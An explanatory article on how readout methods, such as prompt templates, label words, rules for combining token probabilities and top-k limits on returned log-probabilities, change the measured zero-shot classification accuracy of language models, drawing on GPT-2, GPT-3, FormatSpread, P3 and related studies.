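# How the readout method changes the measured zero-shot accuracy of language models

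## How a language model is turned into a classifier

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and outputs a probability for every token (usually a word or part of a word) that could come next. A classifier takes an input, such as a film review, and outputs one label from a short fixed list, such as "positive" or "negative". Researchers often test language models as classifiers because labels are easy to mark right or wrong. Since a language model has no output for labels, the experimenter has to decide what text to feed in, which of the resulting probabilities to look at, and how to get an answer from them. The procedure that turns the model's output into a predicted label is called the readout.

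In a zero-shot test, the prompt contains no solved examples and the model has not been trained on the task. Nothing in the test shows the model what form an answer should take, so much of the measured accuracy depends on the readout.

### Tokens and the probability of a string

A language model predicts tokens, which may be whole words, pieces of words or single characters. The full list of tokens is the model's vocabulary. OpenAI's GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, built with byte pair encoding. This method starts from the 256 possible bytes and repeatedly merges sequences that often occur together, so common words end up as one token and rare words as several. Since any text is a string of bytes, the model can assign a probability to any text. A token can include the space before a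 word, so "positive" with a leading space and "positive" without one are different tokens with different probabilities, and an experimenter who looks up the wrong one gets the wrong probability.

For each token in the vocabulary the network computes a raw score, the logit. The softmax function then turns the logits z into probabilities that are all positive and add up to 1:

P(token v | context) = exp(z_v) / Σ_u exp(z_u), where u runs over the whole vocabulary.

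Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate such a distribution with the opening "So long and thanks for". In their example, the next token is "all" with probability 0.44, "the" with 0.33, "your" with 0.15 and "that" with 0.08. A real model would also give some probability to the tens of thousands of other tokens.

Many answers are longer than one token, so a test often needs the probability of a string. The model supplies this one token at a time. After "So long and thanks for all", the textbook's example gives "the" a probability of 0.77. The probability that the opening continues with "all the" is therefore 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. In general, for a prompt x and an answer y made of m tokens,

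P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(y_m | x, y₁, …, y_(m−1)).

This is the chain rule of probability, and it is exact. Each additional token multiplies the result by a number no greater than 1, so a string is never more probable than its own beginning. For this reason alone, long answers tend to score lower than short ones.

Evaluation software works with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum, so log P(y | x) is the sum of the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens. For "all the" that is −0.82 plus −0.26, or −1.08. Log-probabilities are never positive, and a value closer to zero means a more probable string. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* gives numerical stability as the reason for using them. Two hundred tokens with a probability of 0.01 each have a joint probability of 10⁻⁴⁰⁰, which a computer's standard number format would round to zero.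 The logarithm is about −921, which the same format can store.

The calculation also takes little compute, because a model of this type returns a prediction at every position of its input. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) describe how their widely used testing library does it in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*. The software joins the prompt and the answer, drops the answer's last token, and runs the model once. It then adds up the log-probabilities the model gave to each token of the answer. A question with four possible answers needs at most four runs.

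### One film review, step by step

*ZEROGEN* (Ye, Gao and colleagues, 2022) explains zero-shot classification using the review "A deep and meaningful film." Almost any test that scores fixed answers follows the same steps. The template and the two label words here come from that paper, but the probabilities are invented.

1. Fill the template, the fixed text into which the experimenter inserts each review. This gives the prompt "A deep and meaningful film. The sentiment of the movie review is".
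2. Run the model on the prompt. The output is one probability for each token in the vocabulary.
3. Select the tokens or strings to look at. Here they are "positive" and "negative", one word to stand for each class. Suppose the model gives them 0.06 and 0.02. The remaining 0.92 lies on words like "a", "that" and "very", and the readout ignores it.
4. Combine the scores. With one single-token word per class there is nothing to do. An experimenter who also counts "good" and "great" as positive has to add or average the probabilities, and a label of several tokens needs the chain rule.
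5. Correct the scores, if desired. Suppose the template with no review in it already gives "positive" 0.05 and "negative" 0.01, so that the model favours "positive" before any review comes in. One remedy is to divide by these figures, which leaves 1.2 for "positive" and 2 for "negative".
6. Output the label with the highest score. Without the correction that is "positive". With it, the label is "negative".
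7. Compare the label with the true one, which a human annotator supplied. The review is positive, so the uncorrected readout gets the item right and the corrected readout gets it wrong.

With slightly different numbers, the same division would have corrected a wrong label instead of making a correct one wrong. In either case, the network and its output stay the same, and only the calculation applied to that output changes.

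Ye and colleagues write the uncorrected version as p(y | x) = P(M(y) | T(x)), where T is the template and M is the verbalizer, which maps each class to its word. The values of p(y | x) are not a probability distribution over the classes, because 0.06 and 0.02 add up to 0.08 rather than 1. Dividing both by their sum gives 0.75 and 0.25 and does not change which class scores highest.

Accuracy is the share of test items for which the predicted label equals the true label. It means little unless compared with the chance level, which is the average accuracy of guessing uniformly at random. With k labels the chance level is 1/k, so it is 50% for two-way sentiment and 25% for an exam with four options. When the classes are uneven, a second baseline is the accuracy of always predicting the most common label. If 80 of 100 reviews are positive, a program that always answers "positive" scores 80%.

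A model's output can carry information about the task even when its measured accuracy is at chance level. Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.06 to "positive" and 0.02 to "negative" after every favourable review, and 0.05 and 0.03 after every unfavourable one. A readout that picks the more probable word always answers "positive" and scores 50% on a balanced test set. But the ratio of the two probabilities is 3 for favourable reviews and about 1.7 for unfavourable ones, so a readout that answers "positive" only when the ratio is above 2 would score 100%.

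### Fixed candidates or free text

The procedure above scores candidates that the experimenter fixed in advance. Alternatively, the experimenter can have the model generate text and then determine which label the text corresponds to. To generate text, a program selects one token from the model's next-token distribution, appends it to the prompt, and runs the model again, repeating these steps until it reaches a stopping condition. Greedy decoding always selects the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities.

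On the film review, the two methods can differ from the first word. "Positive" has a probability of 0.06, higher than "negative", but "a" may well have a probability of 0.2, higher than both. Greedy decoding would then start with "a" and might continue to "a little mixed, but warm overall". Someone must decide whether that counts as positive, negative or no answer.

The same idea can be worded in many ways, which makes it hard to tell whether a model's answer means the same thing as the correct one. Biderman and colleagues call this the Key Problem and regard it as the central difficulty of the field, since the best tools available for comparing meanings are themselves language models. Scoring a fixed set of candidate answers avoids the problem by limiting the possible answers. Hugging Face points out that this restriction also gives the model a hint, which may help weaker models too much.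 A model whose most probable continuation is nonsense still gets full credit if the correct candidate ranks above the wrong ones.

Free generation is closer to how people use a chatbot, which Biderman and colleagues consider an advantage. A disadvantage is that the marking program may mark a correct answer wrong because it fails to recognise the answer's form. Researchers sometimes have to rely on the generated text, because by 2024 many commercial services that provide access to models returned few log-probabilities or none.

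The kind of model also matters. A base model is trained only to predict text. Jurafsky and Martin describe an instruction-tuned model as a base model trained further on instructions and questions paired with suitable responses. A base model given a question may continue with another question, as in an exam paper. Its prompts therefore tend to look like unfinished documents in which the label is the natural next word, as in the film-review template. Candidate scoring suits base models because it can rank answers even when the model would not generate a usable one. An instruction-tuned model will usually reply to a direct question, but the reply may open with "The" or "This review", so the label word can have a tiny probability as the first token and still appear a few words later.

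### How the practice arose

Before 2019, researchers usually built a classifier on top of the language model. Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues did this with the first GPT model in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training* (2018). For each task, they added a new output layer and trained the network further on labelled examples. In a classification task, such a layer has one output per class, so all the probability falls on valid labels and the most probable class is the answer. They therefore did not need to choose label words or decide how to handle probability assigned to other words.

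GPT-2 dropped the extra layer. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) describes the "zero-shot" setting as one in which the model is tested on a task without any training on data specific to it. The reasoning was that text can specify a task as well as an input. Web pages contain translations next to their originals and questions followed by answers, so a model that predicts such pages well enough should be able to perform these tasks when a prompt specifies them.

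Without the output layer, Radford and colleagues needed another way to extract an answer, and they used a different one for nearly every task. For a test with a missing word and ten options, they computed the probability of each option together with the rest of the sentence after it, and chose the option with the highest probability. For a test on the final word of a passage, most of the errors were sensible continuations that could not end the sentence, so they added a filter to exclude very common words. For questions about a document, they used greedy decoding to generate an answer after the cue "A:". For summaries, they appended "TL;DR:" to the article, generated 100 tokens, each drawn at random from the two most probable, and kept the first three sentences.

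Some of these tests would not count as zero-shot now, because the GPT-2 prompts for translation and factual questions included solved examples. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, noted the ambiguity and defined the terms as they are now used: zero-shot means an instruction with no demonstrations, one-shot a single demonstration, and few-shot several, typically 10 to 100 in that paper. It added that zero-shot tests can be "unfairly hard". For example, a person asked to make a table of world records for the 200-metre dash might not know what to include or how to lay it out.

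GPT-3's readouts varied by dataset as well. For most multiple-choice tasks Brown and colleagues compared the likelihood per token of each answer, to allow for differences in length. For three sets of exam-style questions, ARC, OpenBookQA and RACE, they used a different score:

P(answer | question) / P(answer | "Answer: ")

The denominator is the probability of the same answer after a generic cue without the question. For two-way classification, meaningful words such as "True" and "False" replaced labels such as 0 and 1. Free-text answers came from beam search, which keeps several partial continuations at once (four in this case) instead of committing to one.

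For three datasets, "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" divides the probability of each answer by its probability without the question. This gave better results on the development set, a portion of the data held back for tuning such choices. That is a sensible way to find a good readout, but it means that labelled examples helped to choose the procedure, even though none appeared in the zero-shot prompt or changed the model's weights. The term "zero-shot" describes only what the model received, and the experimenter may already have learned about the task from labelled examples.

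A model's score can change with the readout while its weights stay fixed, as with GPT-3, which leaves open what the test measures. One possibility is that the weights contain a certain amount of ability, which some readouts detect better than others. It would then be fair to give each model the readout that suits it best. Another possibility is that the score describes only the model and the readout together, in which case two models tested with different readouts have not taken the same test. Biderman and colleagues observe that researchers rarely care about a benchmark score for its own sake and want it to stand for something outside the benchmark. The right readout depends on what that something is, and papers that report only an accuracy usually don't specify it.

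## The prompt template

In the prompt "A deep and meaningful film. The sentiment of the movie review is", the last seven words are the template. A human reader would understand the task just as well from many other wordings, but a language model assigns different probabilities to "positive" and "negative" under each one. The experimenter picks one wording, often without giving a reason, and the measured accuracy depends on that choice.

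### The parts of a template

A fuller template for the same task, filled with the same review, might look like this:

```
Decide whether the review is positive or negative.
Review: A deep and meaningful film.
Sentiment:
```

The first line is the instruction. "Review" and "Sentiment" are field names, the colon and the space after it form a separator, and line breaks keep the fields apart. The template also fixes the order of these parts, the capitalization and, in a multiple-choice exam, the numbering style. It also fixes the words just before the answer slot, where the readout looks up the label words.

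The model computes the next-token distribution from all the tokens before it, so each of these parts affects the distribution. An instruction that names the labels tends to make those words more probable later. A field name such as "Sentiment" narrows down what can follow much more than "Output" does. Capitals matter because "SENTIMENT" and "sentiment" consist of different tokens. A heading in capitals may also make an answer in capitals more likely, which takes probability away from the lower-case word that the readout looks up.

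Spacing matters because a token can include a leading space. If the template already ends in a space, the usual token for "positive" would add a second one, so its probability can drop. The trailing space is hard to notice when reading the prompt on a screen.

The order of the parts matters because a GPT-style network processes each token using only the tokens before it. An instruction can therefore influence how the network represents the review only if it comes before the review, but an instruction at the end is closer to the answer slot.

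The words before the slot have the most direct effect, since grammar alone can determine whether a label fits. *Beyond the Next Token* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with the classes "tree" and "insect" and a text unrelated to either. The model gives "tree" a high score after "It is a" and overwhelmingly favours "insect" after "It is an".

### How much small changes move the score

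Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes Pre-trained Language Models Better Zero-shot Learners?*, tested four short templates on Chinese sentiment datasets. Each template came before the review and had a blank with two possible fillings, one for each class. On a set of online-shopping reviews, accuracy was 73.12% with the template "[very/not] pleased" (in English translation) and 55.68% with "[very/not] good". An irrelevant template, "[yellow/green] black", gave 50.49%, about chance level for two equally common classes.

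The irrelevant template also changes the label words, so its low score does not measure the effect of the template alone. The other two share the label words "very" and "not", but in both, the class is represented by a whole phrase, half of which belongs to the template. The gap also varied between datasets. On film reviews the same two templates scored 57.12% and 50.98%.

Lu and colleagues used masked models, which fill in a blank using the text on both sides of it. A GPT-style model predicts each token only from the text before it, so the answer slot has to come after the review. The exact figures therefore do not carry over to GPT-style models.

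For models that predict the next token, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, left the wording alone and changed only the formatting. They used 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks. Their prompts contained one or five solved examples, so these are not zero-shot results. Some of the changes that made a large difference were tiny:

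| Change of format | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the colon after "passage" and "answer" with a space | 4.3% | 82.6% |
| Number two sentences [A] and [B] instead of [I] and [II] | 36.0% | 61.4% |
| Remove the space after "input::" and "output::" | 41.8% | 61.6% |
| Write "COMMENT" and "ANSWER" in lower case | 61.4% | 71.4% |
| Write "Passage" and "Answer" in capitals | 37.2% | 44.1% |

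Lower case helped on one task and capitals on another, so the table shows no general rule. The task with the colons has four classes, so 4.3% is far below chance. The model could get such a score by giving nearly every passage the label of a rare class.

Sclar and colleagues found that most single changes to the prompt template moved accuracy by less than five points. The share that moved it by five points or more was 11% when they ranked the valid answers by probability and 24% when they compared the generated text with the correct answer, so some of the sensitivity may come from the scoring rather than the model.

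To find the best and worst formats for a task, they wrote a program called FormatSpread. It starts from a grammar, a set of rules that generates the combinations of separators, spaces, capitals and numbering styles that a person might plausibly use. The field names themselves never change, so all the formats for a task mean the same thing. The spread is the highest accuracy minus the lowest over a sample of these formats. Running every format on every item would be expensive, so the program treats the formats like slot machines with unknown payouts:

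1. For each format, keep a count of the items tried, N, and the correct answers, S. Describe what is known about its accuracy by the distribution Beta(α + S, β + N − S), which covers the numbers from 0 to 1 and gets narrower as N grows. The starting values α and β reflect the accuracy of the task's original format.
2. Draw one random number from each format's distribution.
3. Take the format with the highest number, test it on a small batch of new items, and update its counts.
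4. Repeat until half the budget is gone.
5. Spend the other half looking for the worst format, keeping the counts and taking the lowest number each time.

This method is called Thompson sampling. Poor formats soon stop producing high draws, so most of the search for the best format goes to those that might still be the best. With 320 formats and 51,200 single-item evaluations, the estimate came within one point of the true spread. When the same number of evaluations was divided equally among the formats, the estimate came within four points.

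Improving a prompt format one change at a time would probably not work. Sclar and colleagues looked at sequences of three formats, each differing from the previous one by a single change. Accuracy rose or fell steadily in about a third of the sequences, which is what a random order would give.

With ten random formats per task, the median spread was 7.5 points, and the largest for LLaMA-2-13B was 76 points. The spread is the difference between the highest and lowest accuracy, so it grows as more formats are tested. With 320 formats and one solved example, LLaMA-2-70B had a median spread of 17.1 points and a maximum of 87.6. GPT-3.5 had a median of 6.4 and a maximum of 56.2, but the two models are hard to compare because GPT-3.5 was scored by matching text and LLaMA by ranking probabilities. A format picked at random will usually give an accuracy nearer the middle of the range. Over 500 formats,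 accuracy on a typical task had a standard deviation of about four points.

### Whether a good template transfers

Sclar and colleagues found little sign that the same templates work better across models. If they did, researchers could agree on a good one and use it for every model. When one format scored lower than another on LLaMA-2-7B, it also scored lower on LLaMA-2-13B in 57% of cases, where chance would give 50%. Between Falcon-7B and its instruction-tuned version, the agreement was 61%.

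Voronov, Wolf and Ryabinin (2024), in *Mind Your Format*, tested prompt templates on 21 models from 8 families, the largest with 70 billion parameters, using four standard classification datasets. They built the templates by combining four ways to introduce the input (such as "text:" or nothing), seven or nine ways to introduce the answer (such as "sentiment:" or "It was"), two separators between input and answer, and three separators between solved examples. This gave 216 templates for film reviews and 168 for each of the other datasets. In each setting they drew ten templates at random and reported the mean accuracy and its standard deviation.

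With two solved examples in the prompt, Falcon 40B averaged 79% on film reviews, with a standard deviation of 17 points. Poor templates brought even the strongest models down to the level of guessing. Without examples, Falcon 40B averaged 76%, with a standard deviation of only 5 points. The 17-point standard deviation overstates the effect of the template because it also includes variation between three sets of examples. Some other zero-shot results varied more, with standard deviations of 12 points for Llama 3 8B Instruct on film reviews and 14 points for Pythia 6.9B on news topics.

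Voronov and colleagues tested whether the templates that work best for one model also work best for others. They ranked the same 30 templates for each of 19 base models and compared the top ten between models. On average, the tenth-best template reached about 90% of the accuracy of the best one, so any template in the top ten was a reasonable choice. For each pair of models, they divided the number of templates in both top tens by the number in at least one. Two random lists would score about 0.2, and a score above 0.5 requires at least seven shared templates. Only a few pairs scored above 0.5, and agreement was low even between models of the same family, which share an architecture and training data. The prompts in these tests included two solved examples, the same ones for every model.

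They could not improve matters by discarding bad parts either. "It was" was the best way to introduce the answer for Llama 2 70B and one of the worst for Falcon 40B. Even for a single model, a part that does badly on average can belong to the best template. The best template they found for Falcon 40B used "sentiment:", which was one of that model's worst introductions on average.

This affects research on prompting methods as well as comparisons of models. Voronov and colleagues collected the templates from the papers that introduced four such methods, including the fifteen formats that Zhao and colleagues tried on GPT-3 in 2021. No two papers shared a template, so a method that appears to beat an older one may score higher only because its template happened to work better.

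### Small models in 2026

Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, tested more recent open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They drew 500 items from each of five benchmarks and ran the same items through five prompt variants, so differences between variants cannot come from the choice of items. The variants were a plain phrasing, one that put the instruction before the input, one that added three solved examples, one that asked for the answer in a different form, and one that left the task implicit.

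The position of the instruction made a large difference on short texts. In the table, "adjacent" is the average of three variants that keep the instruction next to the question. In the "moved" variant, the instruction and the list of labels come first, then the input, then a request for the answer.

| Model | News topics, adjacent | News topics, moved | Film reviews, adjacent | Film reviews, moved |
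|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 74.7% | 27.6% | 84.2% | 62.0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 81.8% | 47.4% | 92.1% | 86.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 78.7% | 33.8% | 92.3% | 48.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 73.9% | 41.6% | 88.4% | 43.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 89.2% | 66.0% | 89.7% | 83.2% |

Accuracy fell in all ten cases, by between 6 and 47 points. The same change raised or lowered accuracy by at most about six points on two sets of harder exam questions. Karmakar and Chatterjee suggest that a single sentence separated from its instruction could be something to classify or something to continue, while the purpose of an exam question is clear from the question itself. They did not test this explanation.

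The position of the instruction is probably only part of the cause. One of the three variants averaged to get the "adjacent" figures contains solved examples, which may have raised the average, and the variants differ in wording as well as in order. Mistral-7B's 43.4% on film reviews is below chance, so some of its replies may have matched neither label.

Across ten instruction-tuned models, the gap between the best and worst of four variants on film reviews ranged from 2.8 points for Qwen-2.5-3B to 91.6 points for a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters. The DeepSeek model was trained on the outputs of a model that reasons at length before it answers. The test allowed 32 tokens per answer, so the DeepSeek model may often have reached that limit before giving an answer. The next largest gap was 50 points, for Mistral-7B.

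A model that is steady on one task may not be steady on another. Qwen-2.5-3B had the smallest gap on film reviews but a gap of 61 points on news topics. Larger models were not reliably steadier. The rank correlation between size and gap ranged from −0.24 to 0.47 across benchmarks. None of these values was statistically significant, though a moderate relationship could easily go undetected with only ten models. The audit did not include the largest models of 2026, which may behave differently.

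### Choosing a template without labels

The obvious way to choose a template is to try several on labelled items and keep the best, much as Brown and colleagues chose how to score GPT-3's answers. Two methods need only unlabelled items, so they can be used when a real application has no labels.

Lu and colleagues assume that a model does better on a prompt that resembles its training text. They estimate the resemblance by perplexity, which for a text x of t tokens is

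PPL(x) = exp( −(1/t) × Σ_i log P(x_i | x_1, …, x_(i−1)) ).

If every token has a probability of 0.25, the perplexity is 4. A lower perplexity means the text is more predictable to the model. For masked models, the probability of each token depends on all the other tokens in the text instead of only the earlier ones. For each review and each candidate template, the method fills the blank with each label word, computes the perplexity of each resulting text and averages the perplexities. It then uses the template with the lowest average for that review, so different reviews can get different templates.

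With handwritten templates, choosing by perplexity instead of at random raised the accuracy of the masked model RoBERTa on the shopping reviews from 72.49% to 85.12%. On three English datasets the average gain was less than two points, and on one of them RoBERTa did slightly worse than with random choice. On a Chinese dataset of scientific subjects, the accuracy of the masked model BERT fell from 27.57% to 23.36%. The method was also unreliable with automatically generated templates, which were so similar that their perplexities hardly differed.

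Across the four main sentiment datasets, the template with the lowest perplexity was the best about 10% of the time and the second best about 60%. Perplexity is also biased towards long texts, so the candidates need to be of similar length. A more basic weakness is that perplexity measures how ordinary a prompt looks, not whether the model's answers differ between good and bad reviews. In the experiment with four templates, "[very/not] pleased" had the lowest perplexity on takeaway reviews, but its accuracy was 67.80%, compared with 69.72% for "[extremely/less] pleased".

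Sorensen, Robinson and colleagues (2022), in *An Information-theoretic Approach to Prompt Engineering Without Ground Truth Labels*, look at the answers instead. For each template f they estimate the mutual information between the prompts f(X) and the model's answer Y, and they choose the template with the highest value:

I(f(X); Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | f(X)).

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For a probability distribution p over the labels, it equals −Σ p log p, so it is zero when one label has all the probability and highest when all labels are equally likely. The estimate of H(Y) is the entropy of the model's average label distribution over all N items. The estimate of H(Y | f(X)) is the average of the entropies of the N individual distributions. A template therefore scores well if the model is confident about each item but does not give all the items the same label.

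Suppose that under one template the model gives "positive" a probability of 0.9 for every review. The average distribution is then the same as the distribution for each review, so the entropy of the average and the average entropy are both 0.325 (with natural logarithms), and the mutual information is zero. Under another template, the model gives "positive" a probability of 0.9 for half of the reviews and 0.1 for the other half. The average entropy is still 0.325, but the average probability is now 0.5, which has an entropy of 0.693, so the mutual information is 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368.

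The formula would give the same 0.368 if the model called all the good reviews negative and all the bad ones positive, because mutual information measures how much the answers depend on the input, not whether they are right. The method therefore relies on the model already connecting the label words with the correct classes.

Sorensen and colleagues wrote 20 templates for each of eight datasets and tested them on eight GPT-style models. Some templates contained solved examples, so only part of the evidence is zero-shot. On the largest model, GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters, the template their method chose was better than average on every dataset and the best of the 20 on three of them. Averaged over the datasets, it closed 90% of the gap between the average template and the best one. Even with two unlabelled items, the method chose templates far better than average.

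The method worked less well on smaller models. Using GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters to choose its own templates closed only 11% of the gap. Two datasets, WiC and COPA, were particularly difficult. On WiC, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, no template did much better than chance, so choosing among them could help little. On COPA, which asks for the more plausible cause or effect of an event, only the largest model clearly beat chance, and its success depended on a single template, without which the method's choice would have been much worse.

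Templates chosen on one model often helped another. Those chosen on the 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 closed 76% of the gap on the largest version. This is more encouraging than Voronov and colleagues' result, perhaps because the two sets of templates differ. Some of the 20 templates are quizzes with solved questions, and others are single sentences. Such large differences may affect accuracy similarly across models, while small ones, such as "text:" versus "sentence:", affect it differently from model to model.

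### Reducing the effect of the template

Another approach is to combine several templates. Voronov and colleagues ran each item through five templates, averaged the label probabilities and output the label with the highest average. On film reviews with two solved examples, this raised Falcon 40B's accuracy from 79% to 93% and cut the standard deviation from 17 points to 1. Taking a majority vote instead worked poorly when there were many classes. Averaging needs five model runs per item instead of one, and the published tests of it all use prompts with examples.

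Qian and colleagues keep the single template but change which token positions they read. They argue that much of the sensitivity to wording comes from relying on the next token alone. That token comes right after the template, so the template's last words affect it most, and the model may put a word like "so" or "very" there before the answer. Later positions should depend less on the exact wording.

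Letting the model write out an answer would reach those positions, but each answer is only one of many possible continuations. On LLaMA 2 70B, generated answers averaged 46.7% over seven datasets, compared with 53.3% for the next-token readout, and varied more between prompts. The ideal would be the probability of a label word c at a later position, whatever comes in between:

P(c after i further tokens | x) = Σ_w P(w | x) × P(c | x, w), where w runs over all strings of i tokens.

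This sum has far too many terms to compute. With GPT-2's vocabulary, there are about 2.5 billion strings of just two tokens. The method, called P3, replaces all these strings with meaningless placeholders. It appends copies of the token that LLaMA 2 reserves for unknown characters and runs the model once. Since the model returns a distribution at every position, this run gives an estimate for each later position. Nothing guarantees that the estimate is close to the true sum, so the argument for the method depends on its results.

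Qian and colleagues tested it on the same seven datasets with more than 30 prompts for each. On LLaMA 2 13B, average accuracy rose from 56.5% to 68.7%, and the standard deviation across prompts fell from 10.2 points to 0.9. On LLaMA 2 70B, accuracy rose from 53.3% to 67.5%, but the standard deviation fell only from 9.0 points to 6.0, and it rose on two of the three sentiment datasets.

The procedure differed between the two models. For the 13B model, it used a single later position, which moved further out as the input got longer. For the 70B model, it took a vote over a range of positions and corrected for the model's bias toward certain labels, so later positions may not account for all of the gain.

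P3 also worked without a template, when the prompt consisted of only the text and the placeholders. On the 13B model, accuracy on every dataset stayed within about one point of its average with written prompts. On the 70B model, accuracy on short film reviews dropped from 71.2% to 65.3%. Accuracy can be low even when it varies little between prompts. On a dataset with seven emotions, the 13B model's accuracy varied by less than two points between prompts but was only 41.6%.

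## From next-word probabilities to a class label

After choosing the template, the experimenter has to turn the model's next-token probabilities into a label. This means deciding which words stand for each class and, if a class has several words, how to combine their probabilities. Either decision can change which label an item receives.

### Rules for combining probabilities

Let P(v) be the probability that the next token after the prompt is v, and let V_c be the list of label words for class c. Each rule below scores every class and outputs the one with the highest score.

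| Rule | Score of class c |
|---|---|
| One label word | P(v_c), where v_c is the only word in the list |
| Best word | the largest P(v) among the words v in V_c |
| Sum | Σ P(v) over the words v in V_c |
| Mean | Σ P(v) over the words v in V_c, divided by the number of words in V_c |

A top-k restriction can come before any of them. It keeps the probabilities of the k most probable tokens in the whole vocabulary and sets the rest to zero.

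Qian and colleagues describe reading a single next-token probability per class as the most common approach. *BTZSC* (2026), a benchmark for zero-shot text classification, does this by giving each class a one-character symbol and applying the softmax function to the logits of those symbols only. This is equivalent to dividing each symbol's probability by the total for all the symbols. The top-ranked class stays the same, but a very low probability can become a high one. If two label words have probabilities of 0.0004 and 0.00001, the first ends up with 98%, although the model gave both very low probabilities. *The Silent Vote* (2026) calls this kind of distortion "Renormalization Bias".

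The sum of the probabilities of "good" and "great" is the probability that the next token is one of the two, because it cannot be both. The best-word rule gives the label that greedy decoding would give if the model could produce only the listed words. The mean treats every word in a list as an equally good indicator of the class. *Knowledgeable Prompt-tuning* (2021) uses the mean for zero-shot tests because it has no parameters to train. When labelled examples are available, *Knowledgeable Prompt-tuning* learns a weight for each word.

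Even a class with a single label word can need one of these rules, because "Yes", "yes" and "yes" with a leading space are different tokens. In *WUGNECTIVES*, Brubaker, Sheffield and colleagues (2025) tested what language models infer from words such as "because" and "although". For yes-or-no questions, they checked several spellings of each answer and chose the answer with the most probable spelling. *TabSHAP* (2026), a method for measuring how much each input feature contributes to a prediction, instead adds up the probabilities of the spellings that are among the k most probable tokens.

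For different spellings of one word, adding their probabilities seems better than using only the most probable spelling. Suppose "Yes" has a probability of 0.3, "yes" 0.2 and "No" 0.4. The model is more likely to answer yes (0.5 in total) than no, but the best-spelling rule outputs "No" because the probability of yes is split between two spellings.

### One prompt, opposite labels

The following numbers are invented. A prompt ends in "The film was", and the model gives these probabilities for the next token:

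| Token | Probability |
|---|---|
| a | 0.15 |
| bad | 0.10 |
| good | 0.08 |
| great | 0.07 |
| wonderful | 0.03 |
| enjoyable | 0.02 |
| terrible | 0.01 |
| any other token | below 0.01 |

The positive list is "good", "great", "wonderful" and "enjoyable". The negative list is "bad" and "terrible".

| Rule | Positive | Negative | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable token | – | – | none ("a") |
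| One word: good / bad | 0.08 | 0.10 | negative |
| One word: great / terrible | 0.07 | 0.01 | positive |
| Best word in each list | 0.08 | 0.10 | negative |
| Sum | 0.20 | 0.11 | positive |
| Mean | 0.050 | 0.055 | negative |
| Sum within the top 3 | 0.08 | 0.10 | negative |
| Sum within the top 4 | 0.15 | 0.10 | positive |

Both word pairs are reasonable choices, but they give different labels because the model rates "bad" as more probable than "good" and "great" as more probable than "terrible". Part of this difference may be unrelated to the film, since some words are more probable than others after any prompt. A correction for frequent words can reduce that effect.

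The sum favours the longer list, since each additional word can only raise it. The positive list has four words and the negative list two. Adding more negative words would narrow the gap, but each of them has a probability below 0.01, so it would take at least ten to reverse the result.

The mean has the opposite weakness, because a rare word lowers the average of its list. Dropping "enjoyable" raises the positive mean from 0.050 to 0.060 and makes the label positive. Adding "awful", with a probability of 0.005, to the negative list instead lowers the negative mean to 0.038, which also makes the label positive. In both cases, the label changes because of a word the model was unlikely to produce. If the lists are of equal length, the sum and the mean give the same label, but it can still depend on which words are in the lists.

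A top-k restriction sets the probability of every word outside the k most probable to zero, which lowers the score of a class whose probability is spread over many words. In the example, the top 3 contains "bad" and only one of the four positive words. The top 4 also includes "great", and the label changes. If k = 1, or if k = 3 and the only label words are "great" and "terrible", no label word remains and the item gets no label.

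The best-word rule is less sensitive to the restriction. The most probable listed word is the last one that a lower k removes, so the label stays the same until no listed word is left. With the mean, the experimenter also has to decide whether to divide by the full length of the list or by the number of words that remain. Within the top 6, dividing by the full length ties the two classes at 0.05, while dividing by the number of remaining words gives 0.05 for positive and 0.10 for negative.

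Zeros also cause trouble in later calculations. The logarithm of zero is undefined, and normalising the scores fails if they are all zero.

### When the tester sees only the top tokens

An experimenter who runs an open model can read the probability of every token, but the company behind a commercial model decides what its interface returns. *MORABLES* (Marcuzzo, Zangari and colleagues, 2025), which tested models from 2024 and early 2025, reports that OpenAI's interface returned log-probabilities for only the 20 most probable tokens from GPT-4o. None were available to the researchers for Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or the reasoning models GPT-o3-mini and DeepSeek R1. Experimenters therefore often have to use a top-k restriction.

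The benchmark has 709 fables, each with five possible morals, and the model answers with the letter of one of them. The option letters were always among GPT-4o's 20 most probable tokens. Label words are less certain to be among them, particularly when the template does not mention the labels, because many other words may fit the same position.

A token missing from the list that the interface returns cannot be more probable than the last token on it. So if each class has a single label word and only one of the two words is on the list, the class with the listed word has the higher probability. The same holds for the best-word rule, but summing the probabilities of each class's label words can give the wrong class, because several missing words may together be more probable than the listed ones.

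In the invented example, an interface that returned four tokens would show a positive sum of 0.15 and a negative sum of 0.10. "Terrible" could have any probability up to 0.07, the value for "great", so the true negative sum could reach 0.17. If the interface also returned a fifth token, "wonderful" at 0.03, the negative sum would be at most 0.13 and the positive sum at least 0.18, so the label would be certain without the remaining probabilities. A tester can run this check on every item and report how many remain undecided.

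If the interface returns no probabilities, the tester has to use the generated text. To check whether this changes the result when the answer is a letter, Marcuzzo and colleagues compared the first token the model generated with the most probable option letter in the same run. The generated token depends on the temperature, a number by which the program divides the logits before applying softmax. As the temperature approaches zero, the program always picks the most probable token, so the two methods agree as long as that token is an option letter. They therefore used a temperature of 1, at which the program samples from the model's unchanged probabilities.

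| Model | Generated token | Most probable option letter |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 70.0% ± 0.6 | 71.0% ± 1.1 |
| GPT-4o | 83.0% ± 1.7 | 81.5% ± 2.1 |

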